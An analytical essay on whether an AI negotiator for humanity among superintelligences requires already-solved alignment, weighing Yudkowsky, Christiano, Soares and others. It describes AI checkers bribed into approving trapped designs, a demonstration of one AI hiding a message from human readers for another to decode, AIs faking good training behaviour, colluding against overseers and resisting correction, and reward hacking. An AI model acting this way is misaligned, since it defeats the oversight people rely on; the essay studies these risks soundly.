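# The Objection That an AI Representative for Humanity Presupposes Solved Alignment

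## Why humans might need an AI to act for them among superintelligences

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and negotiation. Nobody has built one yet. The main worry about building one is that it might not be aligned. An aligned AI reliably tries to do what its human principals want, or what is good for them. (A principal is anyone on whose behalf someone else acts, such as a lawyer's client.) Developers train an AI by adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. Alignment is hard to guarantee because a system can score well without sharing any of its trainers' goals.

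There might be several superintelligences, rather than the single misaligned one that people discussing the danger often imagine outmanoeuvring everybody. In a multipolar world, several AI systems have comparable power and none dominates. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes two ways this could happen. Either no laboratory gets far ahead of the others, or one gets ahead but deliberately runs several systems at once, hoping to play them off against each other.

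Some writers expect misaligned superintelligences to find it easier to deal with one another than with people, and so to form a coalition against humanity rather than hold each other back as rivals. One proposed remedy, the representation proposal, is for humanity to take part in the cooperation among superintelligences through an AI of its own, which would follow what the other systems are doing and bargain for humans. Critics object that anyone able to build such a representative would already have solved most of the problem that made it necessary. To judge that objection, one has to know why anyone thinks humans would be shut out of the cooperation.

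### Twenty superintelligences, plus humanity

The best-known statement of the exclusion claim is point 34 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines humanity alongside twenty superintelligences with different utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how much the system wants them). He writes that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" (an arrangement that no party has reason to abandon on its own) is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

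His reason, given in a parenthesis, is that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of superintelligences. The underlying thought is that every deal needs some ground for trust. People rely on courts, on reputation and on the fact that most of us lie badly. Two programs could also, at least in principle, each examine how the other works and predict whether it will keep its word. A party that cannot do this has only the promise to go on. Humans are also harder for others to verify, since a parliament cannot open itself to inspection the way a program can.

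Point 35 uses the same idea to argue against any scheme in which one AI polices another. Suppose humans want a nanosystem, a piece of molecular-scale machinery far too complicated for them to evaluate. They ask one superintelligence to design it and another to check the design for traps. Unknown to them, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The humans are counting on the two having different goals, so that the checker has no reason to keep quiet if the design would give the designer control of the world.

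In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI that designs a machine gives the AI that checks it a reason to approve the design. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with whatever agent checks its designs, provided that agent approves them. It does not need to know that the checker wants paperclips, because half the universe is useful for almost any goal. The checker studies the designer to confirm that the commitment is real, then approves the design. The humans see two AIs with unrelated goals agree that the machine is safe.

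Yudkowsky does not write out the arithmetic, but it shows how much the argument depends on whether the checker trusts the designer. Let *r* be the share of the universe that the checker can expect if it reports honestly, and *p* the checker's estimate of the probability that the designer will hand over the promised half. If the designer keeps everything when it cheats, approving the design is worth *p*/2 to the checker, so the checker approves whenever *p*/2 is greater than *r*. Between ordinary conspirators, *p* drops towards zero, because the designer has no further use for the checker once the design is approved, and the checker expects this. Inspection keeps *p* high by letting the checker verify that the designer will keep its promise. With *p* at 0.9, the humans would have to offer the checker 45% of the universe to keep it honest.

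Yudkowsky adds a version for readers who distrust arguments that rely on commitments. The designer hides code for a new superintelligence in the nanosystem, written so that a superhuman checker can see that the new superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. Neither has to keep a promise afterwards, because the new superintelligence carries out the division.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, presents a newer version of the claim that depends less on AIs reading each other's code. If two AIs find each other's minds hard to inspect, they might redesign themselves to be legible to each other, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trust to represent their combined interests. Humans invited into such a project could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell an honest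 proposal from a swindle.

The If Anyone Builds It supplement also argues that an AI which robbed humans might not get a reputation among the other AIs as a thief. The AIs could respect each other's property while ignoring ours, just as nobody thinks a farmer less honest for taking eggs from his hens. This comparison leaves out that humans, unlike hens, are building the AIs and for a while will decide which ones run. The supplement is also unsure that there will be many AIs, and calls it a hard call whether one system will get ahead and dominate.

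### How much depends on reading code

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's alarm, replied to Yudkowsky's list within weeks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argued that reasoning about code is unlikely to matter much for early cooperation between AIs, because the systems will probably be messy. The "code" of a modern AI is mostly an enormous set of numbers tuned by training, and having a copy of them is not enough to predict what the system will do. Christiano therefore expects AIs to judge each other, and themselves, by watching behaviour and by using the same kinds of tools and reasoning that humans use.

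If he is right, the checker sees the designer's promise roughly as a competent human auditor would, and *p* stays low. The gap between humans and AIs is then a matter of degree.

Christiano's reply covers only the early period. He accepts that AI systems will eventually be wildly superhuman, but he objects that Yudkowsky takes considerations that are important in the long run and asserts, without argument, that they apply from the start. The reply therefore postpones the exclusion of humans but does not refute it. Christiano would still value the delay, because he also expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes overwhelmingly dangerous.

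The supplement's other routes partly answer the messiness point, since an AI that cannot interpret a messy rival can still propose that they build a cleaner AI together. But they would then have to make a mind whose goals they can vouch for, which is itself an alignment problem. An AI that has not solved it has much the same reason as a human to be wary of the new AI. The exclusion claim therefore looks plausible for mature superintelligences that understand how minds like theirs work, but much less plausible for the first systems to surpass us.

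Christiano also responds to point 35 by arguing that a system of checks can rely on gradient descent instead of on what the AIs want. Gradient descent is the training procedure that adjusts a network step by step towards better scores. Developers can keep searching until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, and training will favour a checker that catches bad designs over one that approves them. Yudkowsky's argument then requires both that the AIs will cooperate and that no activity humans can verify and train for would work as a check. Christiano grants that he may be misreading point 35, which could be aimed at weaker proposals than the ones researchers take seriously.

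Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people can recognise a good objection when an AI shows them one. Christiano thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. Yudkowsky argues in his list that humans could not check any output powerful enough to save the world. Nobody has settled this, and the nanosystem is about the hardest case for Christiano's side.

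### Sending an AI instead

If humans are excluded from bargaining among superintelligences, whether early or late, they might still be able to build an AI to bargain for them. This possibility makes the representation proposal appealing. Several groups have published similar proposals, though usually for milder settings than a bargain among twenty superintelligences.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any conspiracy. AI replaces human work and judgement in the economy, culture and government, and institutions that no longer depend on people gradually stop serving them. In one example, AI systems come to draft and interpret most legislation, and citizens may be unable to understand or navigate the law without AI help. People may also need AI to review the decisions of an AI-run bureaucracy.

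Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates who can "advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" while coping better with the competition that pushes humans out. They give the idea a single sentence and don't explain how to build such a delegate. Alongside it, they suggest requiring that AI systems or their outputs be understandable enough for people to keep navigating law, institutions and science themselves, which would make delegates less necessary.

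Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, envisions AI agents as people's "faithful representatives" that would continuously align themselves to our preferences and find partners, negotiate and verify on our behalf. The thesis is about transaction costs, the time and money that people spend on finding each other, agreeing terms and enforcing them. The agents would represent people in everyday business, but their work would include verification, which humans cannot do for themselves according to point 34.

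*Gaming the Future*, a book by Miller, Duettmann and Peterson, divides the work among a society of AIs. Its chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, starts from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence aligned with human interests, because it combines the intelligence of many people and institutions through mostly voluntary dealings. The book would add AIs to that arrangement as numerous specialists, each too small to dominate. Its model is the United States Constitution, which gives officials no more power than their work requires and sets institutions against one another. No single AI would speak for humanity. People would send requests to agents, and the framework and the other agents are supposed to keep each one in line. According to point 35, that check will fail, so whether the plan works depends on who is right in the dispute between Yudkowsky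 and Christiano.

A representative for humanity could be one system acting for everyone or a separate delegate for each person. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, noted that it is unclear whether aligning a set of AIs should mean that each serves its own stakeholder or that the set as a whole serves everyone. One can hold without the other. Kulveit and colleagues warn that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI follows its instructions. In a more exotic variant, the representative is in another possible world and could help only through acausal cooperation, in which parties who cannot communicate each act on their reasoning about how the other decides.

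### Access and loyalty

All of these proposals involve two problems. The access problem is that humans cannot follow, verify or join agreements between superintelligences. The loyalty problem is making sure that the system representing humans really acts for them.

A farmer with a lawsuit in a country whose language she does not speak can get access to the court through any competent local lawyer. But his competence does not ensure that he has refused money from the other side, and a more skilled lawyer could betray her more effectively. She cannot check on him by listening in court, because she does not understand the proceedings, which is why she hired him.

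An AI, too, can have one of these qualities without the other. An AI that understands every clause the superintelligences propose, but then joins their coalition, has overcome the barrier of access only for itself. A present-day chatbot that was perfectly loyal to its user could not help, because the twenty superintelligences would have as little reason to deal with it as with us. Critch and Krueger put loyalty first, calling alignment perhaps the first and simplest prerequisite for safely bringing highly intelligent AI into society. They think more complicated interactions are very unlikely to go well without it, and add that once it is solved, we may soon need ways to manage the interactions between many humans and many AIs.

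Foresight Institute's chapter lists several ways for human clients to keep their agents honest: choosing the agent carefully, inspecting its internals, limiting what it may do, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the effects. It recommends combining them, because one can make up for another's weakness. But inspection and monitoring work badly when the principal cannot understand what she is looking at, which is the difficulty for both the farmer and humanity.

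The chapter reports a small demonstration by de Witt and colleagues. The researchers gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft and told it not to disclose this, but said it could talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest in Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon, which meant little to human readers. A second AI worked out the hidden message and adjusted its investment advice accordingly. The demonstration shows that one AI can read a message in another's output that the people watching miss. Because the researchers arranged the situation, it is little evidence of how often AIs would look for such a channel unprompted.

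Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that a good record in training is also weak evidence of loyalty. Christiano writes that past a certain level of capability, a very wide range of motivations would lead an AI to perform well in training, because performing well is how it keeps its influence. A representative that has served humans faithfully for years may be loyal, or it may be waiting for a negotiation that matters before betraying them. Humans could have a second AI watch it, but they would again be relying on a checker, as they did with the nanosystem. Whether they could trust its verdict would depend on whether training can make checkers compete to find fault, as Christiano hopes.

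## The objection, premise by premise

The loyalty problem is the alignment problem again, for one particular system. An AI that really acts for humans is an aligned AI, and if it can also hold its own among superintelligences, it is an aligned superintelligence. Alignment researchers have been trying all along to work out how to build exactly that. A critic can therefore ask what the representation proposal adds, and can press the question as a dilemma:

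1. Only a reliably aligned superintelligence could represent humanity among superintelligences (the requirement premise).
2. A world that has a reliably aligned superintelligence has already defused most hostile coalitions, meaning groups of misaligned AIs that cooperate at humanity's expense (the safety premise).
3. So the proposal is unavailable in the worlds that need it, and unneeded in the worlds where it is available.

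The requirement premise combines access and loyalty, because a representative needs both. The critic asks for reliable alignment because the representative would face offers as large as the half universe in Yudkowsky's nanosystem story, from parties who are very good at making them. This doesn't settle how reliable the alignment must be.

The requirement may be stricter than it looks, because the representative has to be aligned with humanity, not just with some people. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, a comment from the debate over gradual disempowerment, makes this point about milder proposals, arguing that an AI aligned with its creators need not serve people in general. It adds that even an AI that gave humanity excellent advice would need humans to act on it. The comment compares such advice to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change,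 which describe dire consequences in detail but have not led to action on the scale of the problem.

The safety premise rests on what else developers could do if they knew how to make one superintelligence loyal. They could presumably use the method again, leaving fewer misaligned systems to form a coalition, and the loyal system could also work against those that remained. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano lists ways aligned AIs could reduce the danger without any single decisive act. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy", the untapped opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

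*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is more pessimistic about a similar world. It supposes that developers have learned to build AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at about the human level or above) that do what particular people intend, and that nobody carries out a pivotal act, a step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous systems. The number of AGIs capable of improving themselves would then probably grow. An aligned superintelligence could exist in that world alongside many hostile AGIs.

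The dilemma would be airtight if an aligned superintelligence removed every hostile coalition, but the safety premise covers only most of them. Representation could still help in worlds where a hostile coalition exists alongside the aligned system. Timing leaves a similar gap. People might learn to build aligned superintelligences only after somebody has released misaligned ones, and that knowledge would not undo their release.

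### Where critics have argued something similar

Critics have mostly made this argument against other plans. The closest version is in Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), which responds to people who hope that a misaligned superintelligence would leave humans a few stars as part of a trade. Soares imagines a "paperclipper", an AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips, locked in a box. A human has the key and offers to release the AI in return for half the universe. Soares thinks the AI would manipulate its way out, but he assumes for the sake of argument that the human is immune to manipulation.

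The trade still fails, on his account, unless the human's decision to open the box depends on whether this particular AI would later keep its promise. Suppose the human studies the AI, cannot fully understand it, and guesses that there is a 50% chance it will hand over the promised half of the universe. An expected quarter of the universe seems better than the odds with whatever AI comes next, so the human opens the box. But the human would have opened it for any AI that looked the same, including those that intend to cheat and would end up with twice as many paperclips.

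Cheating humans need not spoil the AI's dealings with other superintelligences either. Soares suggests that it could hide something like a password in the murky parts of its own mind and cooperate only with parties able to find it, which would include other superintelligences but not humans. He admits he does not know how murky an AI's mind could be without scaring off other trading partners.

To make sure the AI kept its side of the bargain, the human would have to understand its mind well enough to tell an honest AI from one that would cheat. She would also have to specify what her half of the universe should contain, in terms the AI really uses, and check that the AI had committed itself to that and nothing else. Soares thinks this is most of the alignment problem. He argues that anyone who can tell that a mind will keep a complicated bargain could more easily tell whether it would do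 good things without one, which makes the bargain "superfluous". "Those who can deal with devils, don't need to", he writes, since they can summon angels. He is unsure whether people could understand an alien mind that well without being able to build an aligned one, though he would bet that they could not, and he expects that building one would take significantly more work.

Replacing Soares's human bargainer with a representative makes one part of his argument easier. He has to argue that a person able to verify the paperclipper could go on to build an aligned AI, whereas a representative already is an aligned AI. But his conclusion that the deal is superfluous does not carry over so well. The human in his story decides whether the paperclipper leaves its box, so once she has an aligned AI, she can keep the paperclipper locked up and do without the deal. In a multipolar world, the other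 superintelligences belong to other people or to nobody and may already be loose, and having an aligned AI does not contain them.

Yudkowsky made much the same point in a parenthetical remark in 2022, during a written exchange with the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler was arguing that people could safely get answers from superintelligent systems they did not trust by using many different systems, restricting how they communicate, and having some of them find fault with the others. Yudkowsky replied, as in his point 34, that the systems would cooperate with each other anyway. He added that humans with enough insight into the AIs to join that cooperation would not need an elaborate arrangement of them. They could negotiate with a single one or, better, "just build an AI such that you knew it would cooperate with you".

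Drexler's plan was meant to work without any single trustworthy AI, so Yudkowsky's advice to build one amounts to telling him to drop the plan. Supporters of representation already intend to build a trustworthy AI, so for them the advice is the first half of the plan. Yudkowsky's point about insight still applies to them. If humans understood an AI well enough to rely on it, that understanding would be the scarce part of any plan that included the AI, and a critic may wonder why humans should use it to build a negotiator.

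In his 2022 post "Godzilla Strategies", alignment researcher John Wentworth compares using one AI to control another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. His main complaint is that such plans are brittle. People bring in an AI overseer because they cannot spot the problems themselves, so nobody would notice if the overseer went wrong.

In his replies to readers, Wentworth concedes that one could probably add such a mechanism to a plan that had already solved the hard parts of alignment by other means, and end up with a viable plan. He gives the example of extremely good tools for seeing what goes on inside an AI, which might take a plan from almost no chance of working to near certainty. Adding a second AI would then contribute little, and might do harm by making everything more complicated. Likewise, a representative could work perfectly well and still owe its success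 to whatever made it trustworthy, which would have protected people anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the theme in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another answer in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. If one AI will not do good work for you, they write, adding more AIs is unlikely to help. They compare the situation to a city of sociopaths supposedly governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children reward informers from a chest of treasure until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone could find a suitable AI to monitor the others, because it would have to be smart enough to see through every trick but too dumb to be a threat itself.

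That rule about adding more AIs assumes that the additional ones are no more trustworthy than the first. A representative would by definition be an AI that does good work for humans, so the rule is not an argument against having one. It does apply to attempts to get a loyal representative out of disloyal AIs.

Another point in the same answer is more troubling for the representation proposal. Once humanity has an aligned superintelligence, the misaligned AIs will never get another chance at the universe's resources, so they have the most reason to look for ways to collude during the last stages of alignment research. A coalition of them that saw a representative nearing completion would want to act before the representative was ready. If so, some worlds that were about to get both an aligned superintelligence and a hostile coalition may end up with only the coalition.

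### Circular, dependent or redundant

These criticisms conflate the charges that the representation proposal is circular, that it depends on alignment in practice, and that it is redundant once alignment is available.

A proposal is circular if it can work only once the problem it is meant to solve has been solved. A proposal to solve alignment by having an aligned superintelligence negotiate for us would be circular in this way. Soares makes a similar objection to several plans in a 2022 survey of alignment research, though he warns that he may be misrepresenting the people he discusses. One plan, as he describes it, is to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that we have basically no idea how to keep an AI aimed at a goal we choose, even one as simple as making diamonds, once its abilities start to generalise far beyond its training,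 and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. A truthful AI would be very useful, but building one requires solving the problem the plan was supposed to help with.

A loyal representative is at least as demanding a requirement. Whether the requirement is circular depends on which problem the representative is meant to solve, and supporters can say they proposed it for the access problem. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, do not suggest that their AI delegates would make the other AIs loyal.

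Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* includes a proposal that, unlike representation, does claim to get around alignment. The hope is that AI systems could critique, supervise and even rewrite one another, so that the right set-up might work even if no single system would be safe on its own. It is fair to ask supporters of that idea where the trustworthiness comes from if none of the parts has any. Supporters of representation don't face that question, because they say openly that they need one trustworthy part.

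In *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), McCluskey replies to Yudkowsky's points 34 and 35 with an example that helps to separate access from loyalty. A kindergarten class wants more cookies than the teachers allow. The children could in principle organise and bargain, but teachers and school boards have ways of coordinating that children lack, and they can draw on a century of experience with children. Each child has about a year to learn how teachers behave before moving on to another class.

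Even if every teacher were devoted to the children, the children still could not take part in a school board meeting. They would need an adult to speak for them, and most of them have parents, whose loyalty nobody had to engineer. So the defence is right that access is a separate problem. But children with kind teachers get along reasonably well without a seat on the board. Being shut out is deadly only if the people inside are hostile or indifferent, and according to the safety premise, a world that could build a representative would seldom contain a coalition like that. The access defence therefore answers the charge of circularity but not the charge of redundancy.

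Some plans look circular because the word "AI" covers systems of very different strength. Eli, who disagreed with "Godzilla Strategies", published a summary of his conversation with Wentworth about it. He pointed out that alignment researchers already used AI whenever they searched the web, because Google's search engine ran on a language model. Wentworth agreed that weak AIs help, but asked whether AIs too weak to be frightening could help enough. Eli guessed that they could contribute at least half of the productivity in alignment research. Wentworth answered that this would only double the pace, and he thought people would either solve alignment or miss by a factor of more than ten. Eli considered a share of 90% or more plausible, but less likely than not.

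If humans keep doing the same amount of work and AIs do a share *s* of the total, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so it doubles when the share is half and grows tenfold when the share is 90%. Eli's more hopeful figure therefore only just reaches the shortfall that Wentworth expects. The plan may well fall short, but it isn't circular, because the weak helpers need less alignment than the system they help to build. Someone could hope to build a representative the same way. All the difficulty would then be in the research, and the representative would be an application of the result.

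The charge of dependence is true. The proposal needs somebody to solve alignment, at least for one system, and it does nothing to bring that about. But a plan can depend on something and still be useful. Officials preparing a vaccination campaign may arrange refrigerated lorries and clinics before the vaccine exists. If the laboratories fail, these arrangements will be worthless. The officials are still right to make them, because the laboratories are working on a vaccine anyway and doses in a warehouse protect nobody. Similarly, people are working on alignment for reasons unrelated to representation. If they succeed, somebody will have to decide whom the aligned system answers to and what it may concede on their behalf.

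Representation's dependence on alignment does limit what supporters can claim. Christiano observes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things might be enough. Representation helps only if one of those things has already worked, so it does not add a separate chance of success. The possibility of sending a representative is therefore no reason to worry less about alignment failing.

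Redundancy is the most serious charge, and the one that could defeat the proposal. A vaccine does nothing until somebody injects it, so the vaccination campaign is still needed after the laboratory succeeds. An aligned superintelligence, however, might deal with the danger itself. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Drexler advised asking whether two approaches are competitors or complements before asking which is better. Representation and alignment are complements as long as a negotiator still has something to do after alignment has succeeded.

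Another form of the charge is that an aligned superintelligence would presumably think of negotiating for humans without being told, so proposing representation in advance might be worth very little even if representation itself were worth a lot. The best answer is that this depends on whom the system serves. A superintelligence aligned only with its makers might negotiate very well, but only for them, so everyone else who wants to be included would need to ask before the negotiations start.

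### What the proposal would be worth

The disagreement becomes easier to see with some numbers. Call an aligned superintelligence that the others would have to treat as an equal an aligned peer. Representation can help only in worlds that contain both an aligned peer and a hostile coalition, so its value is:

value = P(aligned peer exists and hostile coalition exists) × (survival chance with representation − survival chance without it)

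Both survival chances are for worlds with an aligned peer and a hostile coalition. The probability in front of them is the probability of an aligned peer multiplied by the probability of a hostile coalition given an aligned peer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of an aligned peer is 0.3, and that representation raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.2 in the worlds where it matters. A critic who accepts the safety premise might put the chance of a hostile coalition, given an aligned peer, at 0.1. Representation then raises the overall chance of survival by 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. Someone who thinks hostile coalitions often survive the arrival of an aligned peer might put that chance at 0.6, which makes the increase 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.036, six times as large.

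This mistake is easy to miss. Suppose the critic is right that hostile coalitions have a probability of 0.1 in worlds with an aligned peer, and that they have a probability of 0.8 in worlds without one. Across all worlds, the probability of a hostile coalition is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59. A supporter who hears that aligned peers are 30% likely and hostile coalitions 59% likely may multiply the two, along with the remaining factor of 0.2, and get about 0.035. The true figure is still 0.006, because nearly all the hostile coalitions are in worlds with no aligned peer to send. The safety premise is the claim that aligned peers and hostile coalitions rarely occur together.

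The formula also includes the charge of dependence on alignment, represented by the 0.3. The charge of circularity does not appear in it unless someone claims that having a representative would itself make an aligned peer more likely.

The gain of 0.2 also needs care, because it should count only what bargaining adds. The survival chance "without representation" is for a world in which the aligned peer exists and does everything else it can for humans, which might include defending them or finding flaws in hostile systems. If that peer is very capable, representation could add little even when a hostile coalition exists. The gain also depends on what the representative has to bargain with. McCluskey thinks it very possible that humans will have enough negotiating power to get some of their values into whatever joint goal the AIs adopt, but he finds this hard to analyse and says it leaves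 him quite nervous.

The gain could even be negative. Negotiators can give away too much, and a representative less loyal than people believed would do harm from a position of trust. With a hostile coalition at 0.6 and a gain of −0.05, the value is −0.009. This case would match Wentworth's suspicion that the second monster makes matters worse.

Whether 0.006 is small depends on what else the same effort could achieve. Suppose, with another invented figure, that humanity's survival is 50 percentage points more likely with an aligned superintelligence than without one. Then 0.006 is equivalent to raising the probability of getting one by 1.2 points, and 0.036 to raising it by 7.2 points. If the same effort spent on alignment research could raise that probability by two points, research would be the better use of it on the critic's numbers, but representation would be better on the supporter's.

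## How much alignment a representative needs

The requirement premise is that only a reliably aligned superintelligence could represent humanity. A supporter of representation can reply that this standard is too high. People hire lawyers and elect politicians who share only some of their goals, and they usually do better than they would with nobody speaking for them. If an AI with only some human goals could do the same for humanity, representatives might exist even if nobody had solved alignment, and the first half of the dilemma would fail.

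The reply is hard to judge as it stands because "partly aligned" covers very different AIs, from one that never kills anybody but cares about nothing else people value to one that shares nearly all human values but gets a single one wrong.

### Harmless, obedient, devoted, like-minded

People mean at least four things when they call an AI aligned:

- A harmless AI will not kill people, though it may not care how they live.
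- An obedient AI follows its principals' instructions and lets them correct it or switch it off.
- A devoted AI tries to do what is good for its principals, including where they have given no instructions, and treats its idea of their good as something it could have wrong.
- A like-minded AI shares human values in full, so that whatever it wants is also what people want.

An AI can have one of these properties without another. An obedient AI might kill if its principals told it to, and a devoted one might refuse an order that it expected to hurt them.

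Harmlessness is not enough for a negotiator if it only means a rule against killing. An AI with only that rule has no reason to stop other systems from killing people, and could sign an agreement that lets them. A representative has to want people to live. In the discussion of Drexler's proposal, one commenter suggests an AI that tries to maximise human empowerment, roughly people's ability to shape their own future. The commenter expects that it would not kill anyone, because death leaves a person with the least power, but concedes that it might want to change us in undesirable ways. Such an AI would at least bargain for our survival, which would be enough for anyone who asks for nothing more.

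Yudkowsky sets a low standard for alignment. In the preamble to his list, he says he would accept a powerful AI that carries out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He adds that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and that practically all the difficulty is in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty. An AI that barely met this standard could be a very bad negotiator, so a representative has to meet a higher one, and Yudkowsky already thinks we are failing to meet the lower. A world that met the higher standard would probably have met the lower one earlier, and could then have used an AI to end the danger directly, without bargaining. This strengthens the critic's case, but only if somebody is willing to take such a drastic step.

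Point 24 of the list divides attempts at alignment into two approaches. One is to build a "sovereign", an AI that wants exactly what humans would want on reflection and can therefore run the future without further human input. The other is to build a correctable AI, which doesn't share our values exactly but lets us stop or change it. Yudkowsky thinks human values are far too complicated to get right on the first try, which rules out the sovereign. He also thinks any capable planner tends to resist correction, since an AI that has been switched off cannot finish its task. He compares training an AI to be correctable to teaching a system arithmetic and then insisting that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer in training but abandon it on unfamiliar sums.

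A correctable representative would also have trouble making credible promises. If superintelligences can inspect one another, as point 34 supposes, they would see that an obedient representative will break any agreement as soon as its principals tell it to. Its promises would be about as reliable as human promises, and humans would again be left out of the cooperation. The principals could order it in advance to keep a particular agreement whatever they say later, but then they couldn't correct it on that agreement or withdraw if the agreement contained a trap. A sovereign avoids this problem because nobody can overrule it, but for the same reason a mistake in its values would be permanent.

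The representative could also work for pay, as lawyers do, without sharing any human goal. This is enough for most purposes where courts enforce contracts. It would work poorly for bargaining with superintelligences, because they could also pay the representative and would probably have more to offer.

Developers aim for different kinds of AI. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The first of its five core values is "Be faithful to human intent", and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the document as a set of rules of action. The constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's approach is closer to obedience and Anthropic's to devotion, though under the new Spec a model should also check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. OpenAI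 removed an older section headed "Love humanity", which thezvi would have liked to see made more prominent.

### What the other side does with a gap

In most work, a gap in an AI's values matters only when a task involves it. A translator who cares nothing for music can translate contracts for years without harm. In a negotiation, the other side looks for the gap, because the easiest way to get an agreement is to ask for something the representative doesn't mind giving up.

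Suppose humans care about two things, material wealth and a say over their own affairs, and must divide 100 units of each with another side. If humans get *x* units of wealth and *y* units of say, the outcome is worth √(*xy*) to them. They need both, so (50, 50) is worth 50 and (100, 0) is worth nothing. Their representative values only *x*. The other side values every unit of either good equally.

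The other side keeps 100 units if it offers (50, 50) and 140 if it offers (60, 0). The representative also prefers (60, 0), because 60 is more than 50, but the value to humans falls from 50 to 0. The representative would have preferred even (51, 0) to (50, 50).

Nobody in this example lied, and the representative took no bribe. Making it a better negotiator wouldn't help, because it might hold out for (90, 0), which is still worth nothing to the people it represents.

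The result is less harsh if the representative gives *y* too little weight instead of none. Let it value offers at *x* to the power *w* times *y* to the power 1 − *w*. Humans have *w* = 0.5. The other side then looks for the cheapest offer that the representative likes as much as (50, 50):

| Representative's weight on *x* (*w*) | Cheapest acceptable offer | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (50, 50) | 50 |
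| 0.6 | (59, 39) | 48 |
| 0.75 | (66, 22) | 38 |
| 0.9 | (62, 7) | 21 |
| 0.99 | (52, 0.5) | 5 |
| 1 | (50, 0) | 0 |

Supporters of partial alignment are right about the top rows of this table. A representative with slightly wrong weights loses 4% of the value, and many people would accept that from a lawyer. Near the bottom, humans lose almost everything. The loss also depends on how far one good can replace the other. If humans valued *x* + *y*, the offer of (60, 0) would be worth 60 to them instead of 100, which is bad but survivable. So a representative's values can be somewhat imprecise, but they cannot leave out anything people can't do without.

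Similar losses can occur without an opponent if an AI pursues an incomplete goal hard enough. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a human who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one feature means less of another. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in its goal.

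They point out that the minimum might be tolerable, but their main theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. It requires that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the human, and that at least one unmentioned feature can fall very low. For any level of human utility, the robot will end up below it if that feature can fall far enough. This holds whichever features the human chose to mention.

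They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer values the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, so the best result is 5 of each, a total of 20. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement. As it moves resources towards them, the total climbs to 20 and then falls. By the time diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

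Anyone who judged the system halfway through would have seen steady improvement. People who tried out a representative on small deals might be pleased with it for the same reason.

Later work on language models supports this. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that the gap between the score a model trains on and the result people want widens predictably as training pushes harder on the score. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that behaviour that is optimal for an incomplete reward can be strictly worse for the complete one. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) adds that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps without deliberate deception. A representative could therefore fail its principals without intending to betray them.

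Small errors can also matter when they concern means rather than ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an AI gets a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the real goal earns a much larger reward, but the AI must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so it gets more reward on average by staying in the intermediate state forever. A representative that slightly valued its bargaining chips for their own sake might likewise collect them and never trade them for anything people want.

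The most ambitious result of this kind comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an AI with a fixed goal that scores outcomes, and ask how much information about human preferences the goal would have to contain for a very capable AI to pursue it safely. Their lower bound is

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the highest chance a capable AI has of bringing about any single outcome it aims at. Circumstances will rule out most outcomes, so the goal has to identify roughly 1/*p* acceptable ones in advance. *D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. They suggest that *D* might be terabytes and 1/*p* millions or billions, which would be far more than anyone could supply.

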